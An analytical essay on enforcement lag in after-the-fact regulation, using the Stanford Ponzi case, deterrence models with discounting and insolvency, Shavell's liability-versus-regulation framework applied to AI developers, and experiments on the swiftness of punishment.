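# Enforcement lag and whether after-the-fact regulation can keep pace with AI harms

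## The stages between misconduct and sanction

Enforcement lag is the time from the start of misconduct to the final sanction, including payment. It arises wherever an authority punishes a breach after the event, as with securities fraud, price fixing, misleading advertising or the misuse of personal data. The lag matters more with artificial intelligence (AI) because developers often replace a model within months, while a contested case can run for years. If a company has replaced a product several times before a court or regulator decides the case, a fine can still penalize the company and may still discourage others, but an order to change the product may come when nobody uses it any more.

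### The stages in order

Detection lag is the time from the start of misconduct until an authority or the public learns of it. Investigation lag runs from the opening of a case until the authority files charges or issues a first decision. Adjudication lag runs from that point until nobody can appeal the outcome. Payment lag runs from then until the authority collects its fines or the victims get their money back.

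Real cases fit this sequence imperfectly. An authority may know of a problem for years without opening a case. That interval counts towards the total lag but is part of neither detection lag nor investigation lag. Stages can also overlap, as when a court-appointed administrator starts repaying victims before the judge has ruled.

None of the four stages shows when the harm stopped, so we also need to measure the time to first restriction. This runs from when officials first learn of a harm until a binding measure limits the conduct, whether or not a sanction follows. Often the first restriction is an interim measure, a binding order that limits conduct or freezes assets before a ruling. Suppose a regulator learns in January that a chatbot gives children dangerous medical advice, orders the company in March to switch the service off for minors, and fines it four years later. The enforcement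 lag is more than four years, but the time to first restriction is two months. Without the March order, the company might release three successors, with or without the same fault, before the regulator ruled on the original.

These stages belong to after-the-fact (ex post) regulation, in which an authority imposes penalties, liability or orders once conduct or harm has occurred, as in a fraud prosecution. Advance (ex ante) regulation uses licences, tests or standards that a company must meet before or during deployment, as in the approval of a new medicine. For enforcement lag, the main difference is who bears the delay. Under after-the-fact regulation it falls largely on the people harmed in the meantime, while under a licensing system it falls on the company, which has to wait, and on customers who would have benefited from the product. Advance rules also involve a lag, since somebody must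 first write them, and they still require after-the-fact enforcement against companies that ignore the conditions of their licences.

### One case through every stage: Stanford International Bank

Robert Allen Stanford's bank in Antigua issued certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings product. His US company, Stanford Group Company, sold them to its clients as safe investments with unusually high returns. The business was a Ponzi scheme, which uses money from new investors to pay the returns promised to earlier ones.

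*Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns* (2010), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the early history. Stanford Group Company registered with the SEC in 1995. In August 1997, after six days of field work, examiners from the SEC's Fort Worth office concluded that the bank's promotional statements appeared to be misrepresentations, because the supposedly low-risk investments could not earn enough to cover the interest and sales fees. They recorded this in the agency's tracking system as "Possible misrepresentations. Possible Ponzi scheme."

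The examiners referred the matter to the enforcement staff, who decide whether to investigate. The enforcement staff opened an inquiry in May 1998, asked Stanford's company to provide documents voluntarily, were refused, and closed the inquiry in August. Examiners returned in 1998, 2002 and 2004 and reached the same conclusion each time. Three letters of complaint arrived in 2002 and 2003, one from an anonymous insider who wrote of a "massive Ponzi scheme". The examiners held back their new referral until the head of enforcement in Fort Worth had left, and the enforcement staff did not open another inquiry until 2005. The new head of enforcement decided in November 2005 to seek a formal order, which allows staff to compel evidence. In April 2008 the office passed its suspicions to the Justice Department and, at that department's request, effectively halted its own work. It resumed work only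 after Bernard Madoff's much larger Ponzi scheme collapsed in December 2008.

The SEC sued in mid-February 2009 (official documents give both the 16th and the 17th). The judge immediately imposed the first binding restrictions on the scheme by issuing a temporary restraining order against the defendants, freezing their assets, and appointing a receiver to gather what was left for the investors.

Most of the money invested with Stanford came in after officials first became suspicious, judging by figures that the SEC Office of Inspector General (2010) collected. In 1998, examiners estimated that clients of Stanford's US company might have invested as much as $250 million. Stanford's bank had $1.1 billion of certificates outstanding at the end of 2001 and $1.5 billion at the time of the 2004 examination. Its deposits reached $6.7 billion in 2007, and by 2009 it had sold about $8 billion of certificates,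 according to the SEC's complaint. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Repeated inspections that led to no restrictions may even have helped sales. Financial advisers told worried clients that the SEC had given the fund "a clean bill of health", and one investor increased a holding by 150 percent in late 2008 because they trusted the SEC's audits. In a survey by a victims' organisation, about 95 percent of 211 responding investors said that knowing about an SEC inquiry would have affected their decision to invest. That figure is probably too high, because people who have lost their savings see the question differently from people choosing an investment. One Stanford adviser's experience is harder to dismiss. He said his phone "lit up like a Christmas tree" on the morning an SEC questionnaire reached his clients in 2005.

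The delay was partly due to incentives. Senior officials in Fort Worth believed that headquarters judged them by the number of cases they brought, and Stanford's was bound to take a long time. The investigation also faced obstacles. The bank's records were in Antigua, Stanford refused to hand them over, and US prosecutors later alleged that several people, including the head of Antigua's financial regulator, had criminally obstructed the investigation.

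The inspector general's staff nevertheless identified a claim that the SEC could have brought without the missing records. It could have sued the US company under the Investment Advisers Act for recommending the certificates without checking what backed them, which did not require proving the Ponzi scheme. The new head of enforcement did not know that the company was a registered investment adviser. She later called this claim "potentially straightforward", while a colleague thought it would have been just as hard to bring as the alternatives. Schapiro (2010) responded for the SEC in *Statement From Chairman Schapiro on OIG Report 526* that the events dated from 1997 to 2005 and that much had changed since.

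The case is therefore a poor guide to how long SEC cases usually take, but it is useful because it separates the stages clearly. Registration and regular examination are forms of advance regulation. Here they led to suspicion within about two years of the company's registration, but the step from suspicion to a binding order failed.

The Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Stanford* (2026) recounts the events after February 2009. The SEC's suit was on hold during the criminal trial. Stanford was convicted in 2012, and the trial court sentenced him to 110 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $5.9 billion. The civil court granted the SEC summary judgment in April 2013, holding that the convictions proved the civil claims, but it did not enter final judgments until 29 January 2025, in the SEC's fiscal year 2025.

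The large sums in those judgments changed little. The SEC (2025) lists a civil penalty of $5.9 billion against Stanford and $6.76 billion in disgorgement (an order to give up the profits of misconduct) and interest, which he owes jointly with two of his companies. The court deemed his share of the disgorgement satisfied by the forfeiture in the criminal case, and the companies' share by whatever the receiver collects. When the court imposed the penalty, Stanford was in prison and the authorities had long since declared him indigent.

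He was also the only defendant to appeal, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Affirms Judgment Against Leader Of Long-Running Ponzi Scheme* (2026). The appeals court upheld the judgment on 1 April 2026 and refused a rehearing on 15 May. Stanford then turned to the Supreme Court. In the U.S. Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026) of 25 June, the government gave up its right to respond unless the Court asked it to.

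The receiver, who had been collecting assets since 2009, did not wait for any of this to begin repaying investors. The first payments went out in 2013. Insurance Journal (2013) put the largest at about $50,000 and the smallest at $2.81, and quoted a retiree who had lost $820,000 and called the result "the biggest disappointment". Insurance Journal's *Stanford Ponzi Scheme Recovery Tops $1 Billion With Help From Insurers* (2021) reports that the receiver had distributed $443 million among some 18,000 investors by late April 2021. That is about 6 percent of the $7.2 billion scheme. Recoveries have since grown, and Law360's *5th Circ. Ponders Stanford Scheme Receiver's $30M Fee Bid* puts the total at $2.8 billion, though this figure is for money recovered, not money paid out.

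Small sums are still being transferred. According to the Stanford International Bank Joint Liquidators' *JLs Report To Creditors November 2025* (2025), the liquidators in Antigua, who run a parallel process, received another $11.9 million from Switzerland that month and owed two-thirds of it to the US receiver. According to their *JLs Report To Creditors June 2026* (2026), they were still holding earlier Swiss funds until a further distribution became economical. Some investors have started a petition, *17 Years, Half Our Savings Lost*, to demand their twelfth distribution.

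| Interval | Dates in the Stanford case | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 1995 (US company registers; the fraud may be older) to August 1997 | about 2 years |
| Investigation lag, from the first inquiry | May 1998 to February 2009 | 10 years 9 months |
| Investigation lag, from the second inquiry | spring 2005 to February 2009 | just under 4 years |
| Time to first restriction | August 1997 to February 2009 | 11 years 6 months |
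| Filing to final judgment in the trial court | February 2009 to January 2025 | 15 years 11 months |
| Adjudication lag | February 2009 to at least June 2026 | at least 17 years 4 months |
| Payment lag | first payments in 2013, before the final outcome; more due in 2026 | does not fit the definition |

The two rows for investigation lag describe the same investigation. The lag is less than four years if the agency counts from the inquiry that led to the lawsuit, and almost eleven if it counts from the first file it opened. Both figures are correct, so comparing two authorities requires knowing which event each one counts from.

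### Three traps in duration statistics

Even with agreed starting and finishing points, averages of enforcement lag can mislead, and the errors do not all run in the same direction.

*Statistics on detection lag leave out undetected misconduct.* Suppose ten frauds begin on the same day. Investigators discover four of them, after one, two, three and four years, and calculate an average detection lag of 2.5 years. The other six continue. If they all come to light after twelve years, the true average for the ten is 8.2 years, and if they never come to light, there is no true average. Better detection can also raise the reported average. If the investigators improve and uncover two of the six hidden frauds in year twelve, the average for detected frauds rises from 2.5 to about 5.7 years, and a reader of the annual report might conclude that the agency had become slower.

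Averages based only on finished cases can understate how long enforcement takes. Suppose an authority opens ten cases on the same day. Three years later, six have finished, each after one year, and four are still open. The average for finished cases is one year. The average for all ten can't be known yet, but if the remaining four eventually take eight years each, it will be 3.8 years. The distortion is greatest for recent cases, because only the quick ones have had time to finish, so an authority can appear to be speeding up when nothing has changed. Statisticians correct for this by counting each open case as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. They can then report the share of cases finished by a given age, which here is 60 percent within three years. Stanford's civil case would have been missing from any average of finished cases until it ended, almost sixteen years after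 it began.

*If statistics cover only decided cases, the average time to decision rises when an authority clears old files and falls when it drops them.* Suppose an authority normally decides ten two-year-old cases and two eight-year-old cases a year, for an average of three years. If a new director orders the staff to clear the backlog, and they decide five eight-year-old cases along with the usual ten two-year-old ones, the average rises to four years, even though the authority is doing what its critics wanted. If the director instead abandons the old files, the average falls to two years, even though nobody has worked faster and the people who complained eight years ago will get no decision.

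Agencies sometimes drop old cases. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Ditches Allen Stanford Controller Case After Biden Reprieve* (2025) reports that the SEC moved in September 2025 to end its sixteen-year-old civil case against Mark Kuhrt, Stanford's former controller, whose prison term President Biden had cut short. A table of cases that ended in a sanction would include Stanford's sixteen years but not Kuhrt's. For fiscal year 2025, the SEC also disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without bringing an action, which the law firm Cooley puts at 1,095. According to Debevoise's *SEC's Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026), this count includes matters in which the staff found no violation or the company had already fixed the problem, as well as those "otherwise not pursued". It therefore doesn't measure how many cases the SEC abandoned, but an average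 that excludes so many closed matters describes only part of the agency's work.

Dollar totals have the same weakness. The SEC obtained orders for a record $17.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, but its *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of that to the Stanford judgments. The SEC filed that suit in 2009, over a fraud its examiners had suspected since 1997. Without the Stanford judgments, the total is $3 billion, compared with $8.2 billion the year before.

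## What theory says delay does to deterrence

Economists usually assume that a potential offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected punishment. In this model, a fine that arrives years late must be larger to deter as well, but the increase is fairly modest, and interest can reduce it further. Delay does more damage in ways the basic model leaves out, above all when harm keeps growing or the offender runs out of money.

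### The price of a late fine

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility (satisfaction) from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Let Y be the offender's income including the proceeds of the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is then

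p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A rise in either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Risk-neutral offenders care about the average outcome, not its uncertainty, so only the product p × f matters to them. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters them as much as a 50% chance of a $200,000 fine.

Becker discounted the earnings that a prisoner loses over the course of a sentence, but this formula has no term for the years before the punishment begins. Adding one is simple. A fine due in the future costs the offender less than a fine due today, because the offender can invest the money in the meantime. At an annual discount rate r, compounded continuously, a fine F due in L years has a present value of F × e^(−rL). For a risk-neutral offender who gains B today, the offence stops being profitable when

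p × F × e^(−rL) ≥ B

Here F covers everything the offender has to pay, including any order to give up the gain.

Suppose an authority sanctions one offender in three, offenders discount at 10 percent a year, and the fine arrives after 4.6 years. To deter them, an immediate fine would have to be three times the gain, but the delay raises this to 3 × e^0.46, or about 4.75 times the gain. The delay weakens deterrence as much as a fall in the chance of a sanction from 33 percent to 21 percent.

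| Years until the fine | Fine needed at a 5% discount rate | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × gain | 3.0 × gain | 3.0 × gain |
| 2 | 3.3 × gain | 3.7 × gain | 4.5 × gain |
| 4.6 | 3.8 × gain | 4.75 × gain | 7.5 × gain |
| 10 | 4.9 × gain | 8.2 × gain | 22.2 × gain |

This calculation treats the offence as a single event, but many violations bring in money for as long as they continue. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applies a condition that Allain and colleagues derived for price-fixing cartels. To deter the violation, the fine must at least equal the annual illicit profit divided by the annual probability of detection. If that probability is 20 percent, the fine must be at least five times the annual profit, and if it is 50 percent, at least twice the annual profit. The condition assumes that the company pays as soon as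 it is detected. If it pays 4.6 years later and discounts at 10 percent, the minimum fine in the 20 percent case rises from five to 7.9 times the annual profit.

### Why interest weakens the argument

Courts can cancel the discount by adding prejudgment interest, which runs from the injury to the judgment. If a court adds interest at rate i, the present value of the fine becomes F × e^((i − r)L). When i equals r, the delay no longer affects the present value, and a fine of three times the gain (plus interest) is again enough to deter.

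Prejudgment interest can exceed the original award. According to Knoll and Colon (2005), in *The Calculation of Prejudgment Interest*, courts commonly multiply the original award by (1 + r/n)^(nT), where r is the interest rate, n the number of times interest compounds each year, and T the number of years. In 1992 a US appeals court awarded $65 million in damages over the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which had run aground off Brittany in 1978, and another $148 million in interest. An interest rate one percentage point higher would have added $20 million.

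Knoll and Colon argue that the court should charge the interest rate at which the defendant could borrow without collateral. A defendant who doesn't pay at once has in effect forced the victim to make a loan, and should pay what a willing lender would have charged, including a premium for the risk of default. If the court charges less, wrongdoing becomes a cheaper way to raise money than borrowing from a willing lender.

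In practice, the interest rate is often set without regard to the defendant. Under SEC rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, interest on disgorgement starts in the month after the violation and compounds quarterly, normally at the rate the tax authorities charge on underpaid tax. Suppose that rate is 8 percent and a risky young company would have to pay 20 percent to borrow. After 4.6 years, the order costs the company only 58 percent of what immediate payment would have cost, even with interest. That gives the company a reason to drag out the case. *On the Judicial Interest Rate* (2013) makes the more general point that a judicial interest rate can encourage improper delay if the two sides have different opportunity costs.

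Interest does not always apply to penalties either. In *US v. Nat'l Semiconductor Corp* (2008), a case about underpaid customs fees summarized by FindLaw, a US appeals court let the penalty stand but struck out the prejudgment interest on it because the award was mainly punitive. In an older case about farm penalties, reproduced by Justia, the US Supreme Court explained that criminal fines bear no interest because they serve to punish or deter, whereas a government needs its taxes by a particular date to cover its spending.

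In the example, suppose the court orders the offender to give up the gain with full interest and adds an interest-free penalty. To deter the offense, that penalty would have to be twice the gain if there were no delay, and 3.2 times the gain after a delay of 4.6 years.

Discounting is still a weak argument for faster enforcement. A legislature could apply interest to penalties as well, or raise them by 58 percent, and the offender in the model would face the same incentive as under immediate punishment. Real offenders may respond to delay differently, and the next section covers experiments on this question.

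### Harm that grows while the case is open

Interest makes up for a late payment, but it can't undo the harm to other people during the wait. Suppose a faulty product does one unit of harm in its first year, and both its use and the harm double every year. It does 1 + 2 = 3 units of harm in two years and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in four, five times as much. If use had stayed constant, the product would have done only twice as much harm in four years as in two.

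If use doubles every year, each new year adds slightly more harm than all the earlier years combined, so the last year of a delay does the most harm. If use triples every year, four years of exposure do ten times as much harm as two. These ratios are illustrations, not forecasts, because no product grows this fast for long and the developer may fix the fault before anyone orders it to.

In principle, a large enough sanction would limit growing harm too. A company that expected to pay for all the damage it caused, with interest, would treat each further year of damage as a cost and withdraw the product without being ordered to. Accumulated harm therefore matters most when deterrence has failed, perhaps because the company underestimated the risk or thought nobody would catch it. The amount of harm then depends on the time to first restriction. In the example, an order that takes effect after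 two years instead of four prevents 12 of the 15 units of harm, even if the fine comes no sooner.

Deterrence can also fail partway through a case. If a company under investigation expects a fixed fine for its past conduct, continuing that conduct for another year does not increase the penalty. The company has a financial reason to stop only if the fine rises with the length of the violation, or if customers and investors react.

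### When the company cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has, so it can have too little reason to prevent harms that would exceed its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes someone with assets of $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. This person will act as if the liability were $30,000, because a court can't collect the rest. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

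The problem depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell showed that injurers with very low assets then take no care, and that care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care. This gives a stronger incentive, because taking due care removes the liability entirely. Even a company that couldn't pay in full for the harm may therefore find due care worthwhile.

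Shavell's model has no delay in it, but in a slow system deterrence depends on what the company owns when it has to pay. By then it may have failed or paid out its profits to its owners. If such companies fail at a continuously compounded rate of 10 percent a year, only 63 percent are left after 4.6 years. Assuming that failed companies pay nothing, the fine needed in the earlier example rises from 4.75 to 7.5 times the gain.

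Interest at the company's own borrowing rate would offset part of this risk, because lenders also charge for the chance of default. But this only works if the companies that survive can pay the larger sum. A company with only $30,000 loses the same amount whether it owes the original $100,000 or $158,000 with interest.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof defendant, who doesn't pay the appropriate award, from the "disappearing defendant", who never comes before a court. A long delay can produce either, because a company may spend its money before the judgment or dissolve before anyone sues. Even a solvent company may escape liability if the limitation period runs out.

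Managers can also leave before a fine arrives. Suppose a manager will receive a bonus next year for launching a product without safety tests, and has an even chance of leaving within the 4.6 years before the company is fined. If the fine hurts only those who still work there, the manager will give it half the weight, on top of any discount for time. A fine large enough to deter the company's owners might therefore not deter the manager who makes the decision. Becker's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that the same person collects the gain and pays the fine.

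### When the law caps the fine

Becker concluded that because catching offenders is expensive, the cheapest way to achieve a given level of deterrence among risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. By the same reasoning, a slow authority could still deter offenders if its fines were large enough. But insolvency and legal caps limit how much offenders can be made to pay.

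With fines capped at $10 million and the same one-in-three chance of a sanction, an immediate fine at the cap makes any violation that gains less than $3.3 million unprofitable. If the fine comes after 4.6 years without interest, that threshold falls to $2.1 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. A violation that earns $500,000 in its first year, with earnings doubling each year, gains $1.5 million in two years and $3.5 million in three, by which time even an immediate fine at the cap would be too small. The authority could still deter a company by making it give up the gains on top of the fine, if the law allows this and the money is still there.

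In the customs case, a cap and a ban on interest together kept the penalty from reflecting the delay. The trial court had set the penalty at $250,840.21, the statutory maximum, according to the opinion on Justia. Once the appeals court removed the interest, the judge could not increase the penalty.

### Choosing between liability and advance rules

These weaknesses don't settle the matter in favour of advance regulation, which has problems of its own. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identified four considerations that should decide between them:

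- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm
- whether the injurer is likely to face a suit
- what each system costs to administer.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned most of these into mathematics, leaving administrative cost aside. Let x be what a company spends on care, a(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one occurs. Society would like the company to minimize x + a(x) × h. Under liability alone, the company instead minimizes

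x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance of a suit and y is the company's assets. Suppose a company could cause $100 million of harm, has $20 million, and faces an even chance of a suit. It will take the care appropriate to a harm of $10 million. If it also expects to pay 4.6 years later, without interest, the figure falls to $6.3 million.

Regulation avoids this dilution because, in the model, every company must meet the standard before it can operate. Its weakness is that the regulator knows the average danger but not each company's, so it sets one standard for all. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little.

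Shavell argues for using both regulation and liability because they have different faults. If three companies could cause harms of $10 million, $50 million and $90 million, a regulator acting alone would set one standard for all three, based on the average harm of $50 million. If the companies also faced an 80 percent chance of being sued and had enough assets to pay, the two more dangerous ones would take the care appropriate to $40 million and $72 million even without a standard. The regulator could therefore lower the standard to suit the safest company, sparing it needless expense, and leave the other two to the courts.

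Combining liability with regulation doesn't always help. If each company had only $20 million and an even chance of being sued, liability would lead none of them to take more care than a $10 million harm justified. All three would do only what the $50 million standard required, so liability would add nothing. Regulation would add nothing if the companies were certain to be sued and could pay in full. Between these extremes, the model favours using both, which the published paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), calls "generally socially advantageous".

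Schwartzstein and Shleifer assumed that courts and regulators both make mistakes, and reached a less favourable view of using regulation and lawsuits together. If an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, fear of mistaken judgments may discourage companies from doing it. It may then be efficient to shield companies from lawsuits if they comply with regulations.

### The four conditions applied to AI

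Consider a large AI developer and a twelve-person company that uses its model to run a chatbot for patients with questions about their medicines.

The developer knows how it trained and tested the model and hears about failures from many customers, so it probably understands the model's general faults better than a regulator does. That favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. The small company knows its patients but can't inspect the model's training, and the developer's next update may make the company's own tests obsolete, so the company could easily underestimate the danger. Shavell extended his economic model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. If companies underestimate the risk, they take too little care even when they can pay for all the harm, and a standard can require them to take more. For example,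 a regulator that had already seen chatbots confuse milligrams with micrograms could require an automatic check on doses.

Suppose the chatbot's errors cause $20 million in injuries and the small company has $2 million. Liability then gives it far too little reason to be careful, and every possible remedy has drawbacks. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can check a company's precautions and adjust the premium, but if they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. A minimum asset requirement would keep out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell (2005) returned to both remedies. A court could also hold the developer liable for harm its customers cause, which would help to the extent that the developer can control them, for instance by cutting off access to the model. A large developer could probably pay $20 million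 but couldn't pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

A patient who takes ten times the right dose has an obvious injury and a chat log to show a court, so a suit against the small company is fairly likely. Suits are less likely when harm is dispersed or difficult to trace. If the chatbot made thousands of patients slightly slower to see a doctor, few would notice and fewer could prove it. The developer is also harder to sue because patients may not know whose model they were using. Delay makes suits even less likely if the companies delete their logs or retire the version that caused the injury.

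Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation when harm is rare, because courts do nothing until somebody complains. Shavell (2012) made a similar comparison between regulation and the negligence rule, under which a court examines a company's precautions only after harm has occurred. A regulator has to check companies whether or not they have caused harm. Inspecting thousands of small companies that use AI in different ways would be expensive. Inspecting a few large developers would cost less, and a single inspection might reveal a fault that affects thousands of products.

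Liability alone is therefore poorly suited to the small company, which may not understand the risk or be able to pay for the harm. But the company is also expensive to inspect, which favours compulsory insurance or a few simple standards over individual licences. For the large developer, liability suits ordinary injuries that victims can trace, while the case for advance rules is stronger where the possible losses exceed what it could pay.

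### What an authority learns by waiting

The advantage of after-the-fact regulation is that a court dealing with an actual injury can find out what the product did, whom it hurt and what the damage cost. Rulemakers acting before release have to guess at all of this. If they guess wrong, they burden harmless products and may still miss the real danger.

The value of this advantage depends on how quickly the authority can act on what it learns. Suppose a new product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and its use doubles every year. A ban would sacrifice $10 million of benefits if the product is harmless, so the expected cost of a ban is $9 million. If the authority waits, a harmful product does $30 million of damage before an order stops it after two years. The expected cost of waiting is then $3 million, so the authority should wait. If the order takes four years instead, the damage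 reaches $150 million and the expected cost of waiting rises to $15 million, which makes the ban the better choice.

The argument for waiting sometimes fails when harm is irreversible. Road deaths are irreversible, yet societies rely on liability to deal with much of the harm drivers cause, partly because lessons from one crash can help prevent others. The argument fails when the lessons from one harm come too late to prevent others. This happens when a single event could do more damage than anyone could repair or pay for, or when the harm continues after the company has stopped what it was doing. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall copies people have already downloaded. An order against the developer could stop its next release but not the use of those copies.

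## Experiments on late punishment

In the discounting model, a delay of a few months hardly matters, but an older tradition gives delay much more weight. The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that the sooner a punishment follows a crime, the more firmly people connect the two. Criminologists call the swiftness of punishment its celerity, as distinct from its certainty and severity. Experiments on celerity offer little support for Beccaria's claim, but they suggest that delay does harm in other ways.

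### Speeding tickets in Říčany

*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) reports the most informative test, which used data from speed cameras on five commuter roads in Říčany, a town near Prague. The cameras record every passing car, speeding or not, so the researchers could follow each car before and after its owner received a ticket. They focused on minor offences, which carried a fine of 900 Czech crowns (about $40), due within 15 days of the ticket's delivery. Owners who missed the deadline risked owing up to 5,000 crowns in total.

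Some tickets went out late by accident. In autumn 2014 the cameras were recording offences, but the town couldn't send tickets until the police had approved each camera. The following spring, a fifth camera recorded more offences than the staff could process, and the median wait grew from 5 to 90 days. The researchers analysed 14,251 tickets from this backlog period.

The researchers created the other delays themselves. From October 2015, the town's software put each day's offences in random order. One employee sent out tickets for about a third of the newest cases within four days, while the rest typically waited two to four weeks. These 11,232 additional tickets are the better evidence on very quick ticketing, because chance decided who got a quick ticket. Only the backlog period offers much evidence on long delays, but the wait during that period depended partly on the camera and the date,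 so the researchers had to adjust for both.

Late tickets reduced prompt payment. In the backlog period, owners paid 72.2 percent of tickets on time when the town sent them between five days and four weeks after the offence. The rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for tickets sent after four to eight weeks, and 6.8 points lower for those sent after twelve to sixteen weeks. These differences amount to a relative fall of 7 to 9 percent. The randomized tickets can neither confirm nor rule out this effect, because fewer than 3 percent of them took longer than four weeks. They provide weak evidence that sending tickets within a day raised prompt payment by about 4 points.

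Dušek and Traxler think a late ticket makes the authority look disorganized. An owner who ignores a ticket may get away with it, but if the authority follows up, the bill can grow from 900 to 5,000 crowns. An owner who expects that maximum and cares only about the average cost should pay on time if the chance of a follow-up is above 18 percent. A ticket that arrives three months late may convince some owners that the chance is lower than that.

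Payment dropped after about three weeks of delay and then levelled off. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that owners were counting on the town's one-year limit for collecting the fine, because in that case payment should have kept falling with each week of delay. The gap in payment shrank over time. When the researchers counted all payments within 100 or 365 days, most of their estimates for the backlog period showed no significant difference, probably because the town pursued the owners who hadn't paid.

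Late tickets, however, reduced speeding as much as early ones. In the backlog period, the share of rides above the speed limit fell from 24.8 percent to about 14 percent after a ticket arrived, a relative fall of 44 percent. The relative fall in the randomized period was 34 percent. The improvement lasted for all 24 weeks the researchers tracked. Very quick tickets seemed to slow drivers a little more in the backlog period, but that estimate came from few tickets and did not hold up in further checks. In the randomized period, they slowed drivers slightly less. Dušek was still presenting the same findings in June 2026, according to the lecture abstract in Bucerius Law School's *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*.

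### Why the specialists expected something else

Dušek and Traxler also surveyed economists and criminologists who had published research on crime. Of the 255 who answered, 48 percent thought the swiftness of punishment plays a major role in deterring offenders from repeating an offence, and 24 percent thought it plays a minor one. But of those who answered a further question about the evidence, 57 percent called it scarce or knew of none.

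The researchers told the experts that a ticket sent after one or two weeks cut the speeding rate by 10 percentage points, and asked them to predict the effect of faster and slower tickets. On average, the experts predicted a cut of 15.6 points for tickets sent within four days and 6.6 points for tickets sent after four to eight weeks. The Czech data are precise enough to rule out a loss from delay as large as the experts expected. The experts predicted the effect of late tickets on payment more accurately. Their median prediction was a fall of 5 points, close to the measured 5.3, although their average prediction was 12.4 points.

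Dušek and Traxler's explanation is that drivers learn different things from a ticket. The cameras in Říčany have no warning signs and don't flash, so a driver may not know that they lead to fines. Any ticket settles that question, however late it comes. Its date only suggests how soon the next fine would follow. In their model, the expected cost of driving at speed s is

βδ × c(s) × [q(1 − δ) + δ]

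Here c(s) is the expected fine, q is the driver's estimate of the chance that a ticket would come promptly rather than one period later, and δ is the weight the driver gives the next period relative to this one. The term β allows for present bias, an extra preference for today over any later date.

Suppose a period lasts three months and the driver discounts at 10 percent a year, so that δ is about 0.975. If the driver goes from expecting every ticket to be prompt (q = 1) to expecting every ticket to be late (q = 0), the expected cost falls by only 2.5 percent. Present bias doesn't change this figure, because both payment dates lie in the future. The effect would be larger for people who discount the future heavily, as some research suggests criminals do, but the drivers in Říčany showed no sign of doing so.

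Prompt tickets still prevented more speeding, for a reason Dušek and Traxler call mechanical. Drivers slow down when the ticket arrives, so those ticketed earlier slow down earlier. In the weeks after the offence, drivers with prompt tickets slowed down first, and the others followed as their tickets arrived. After week 13, when everyone had a ticket, the groups drove alike.

The benefit can be large even though the date of the ticket has no psychological effect. Suppose a driver makes ten trips a week past the cameras. If the ticket comes twelve weeks later than it could have, the driver makes 120 trips in the meantime. If a ticket cuts the speeding rate by 10.8 percentage points, as it did in the backlog period, the delay allows about 13 extra speeding trips.

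### Cheating at cards

Drivers in Říčany learned of the delay only when their tickets came. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020) told people about the delay in advance, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether slow punishment fails to discourage a first offence.

At a Harvard laboratory, 296 people played 28 rounds of a game in which they guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 units (worth $1) and a wrong one earned 4. In four of the rounds, players could cheat, which guaranteed them the 10 units but reduced a possible donation to the charity Doctors Without Borders. Players who cheated had a 25 percent chance of being caught, in which case they lost 10 units and sat out a round. Cheating still earned more on average, about 6.5 units compared with 4.2 for an honest guess.

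The researchers divided the players into four groups, which differed in when cheats learned whether they had been caught and when the punishment followed.

| When cheats learned the result | When punishment followed | Cheating, as a share of all opportunities | Repeat cheating, as a share of all opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| At once | 3 rounds after | 53.2% | 25.2% |
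| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after | 37.5% | 15.2% |

The fastest and slowest punishments deterred best. The gaps of about 15 percentage points between the second group and the two best ones are large, but each group had only 66 to 85 players. If timing had no effect, chance would produce gaps this large in 2 to 3 percent of experiments. Four groups also allow six comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would leave these simple tests inconclusive. A regression that adjusted for the players' age, sex and earlier choices gave stronger results.

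The pattern fits neither theory that Buckenmaier and colleagues set out to test. Cheating should have risen steadily with the delay if players discounted later punishments, or fallen steadily if a longer wait meant more dread. The researchers suggest that late punishment may deter when people also have to wait to learn whether they have been caught.

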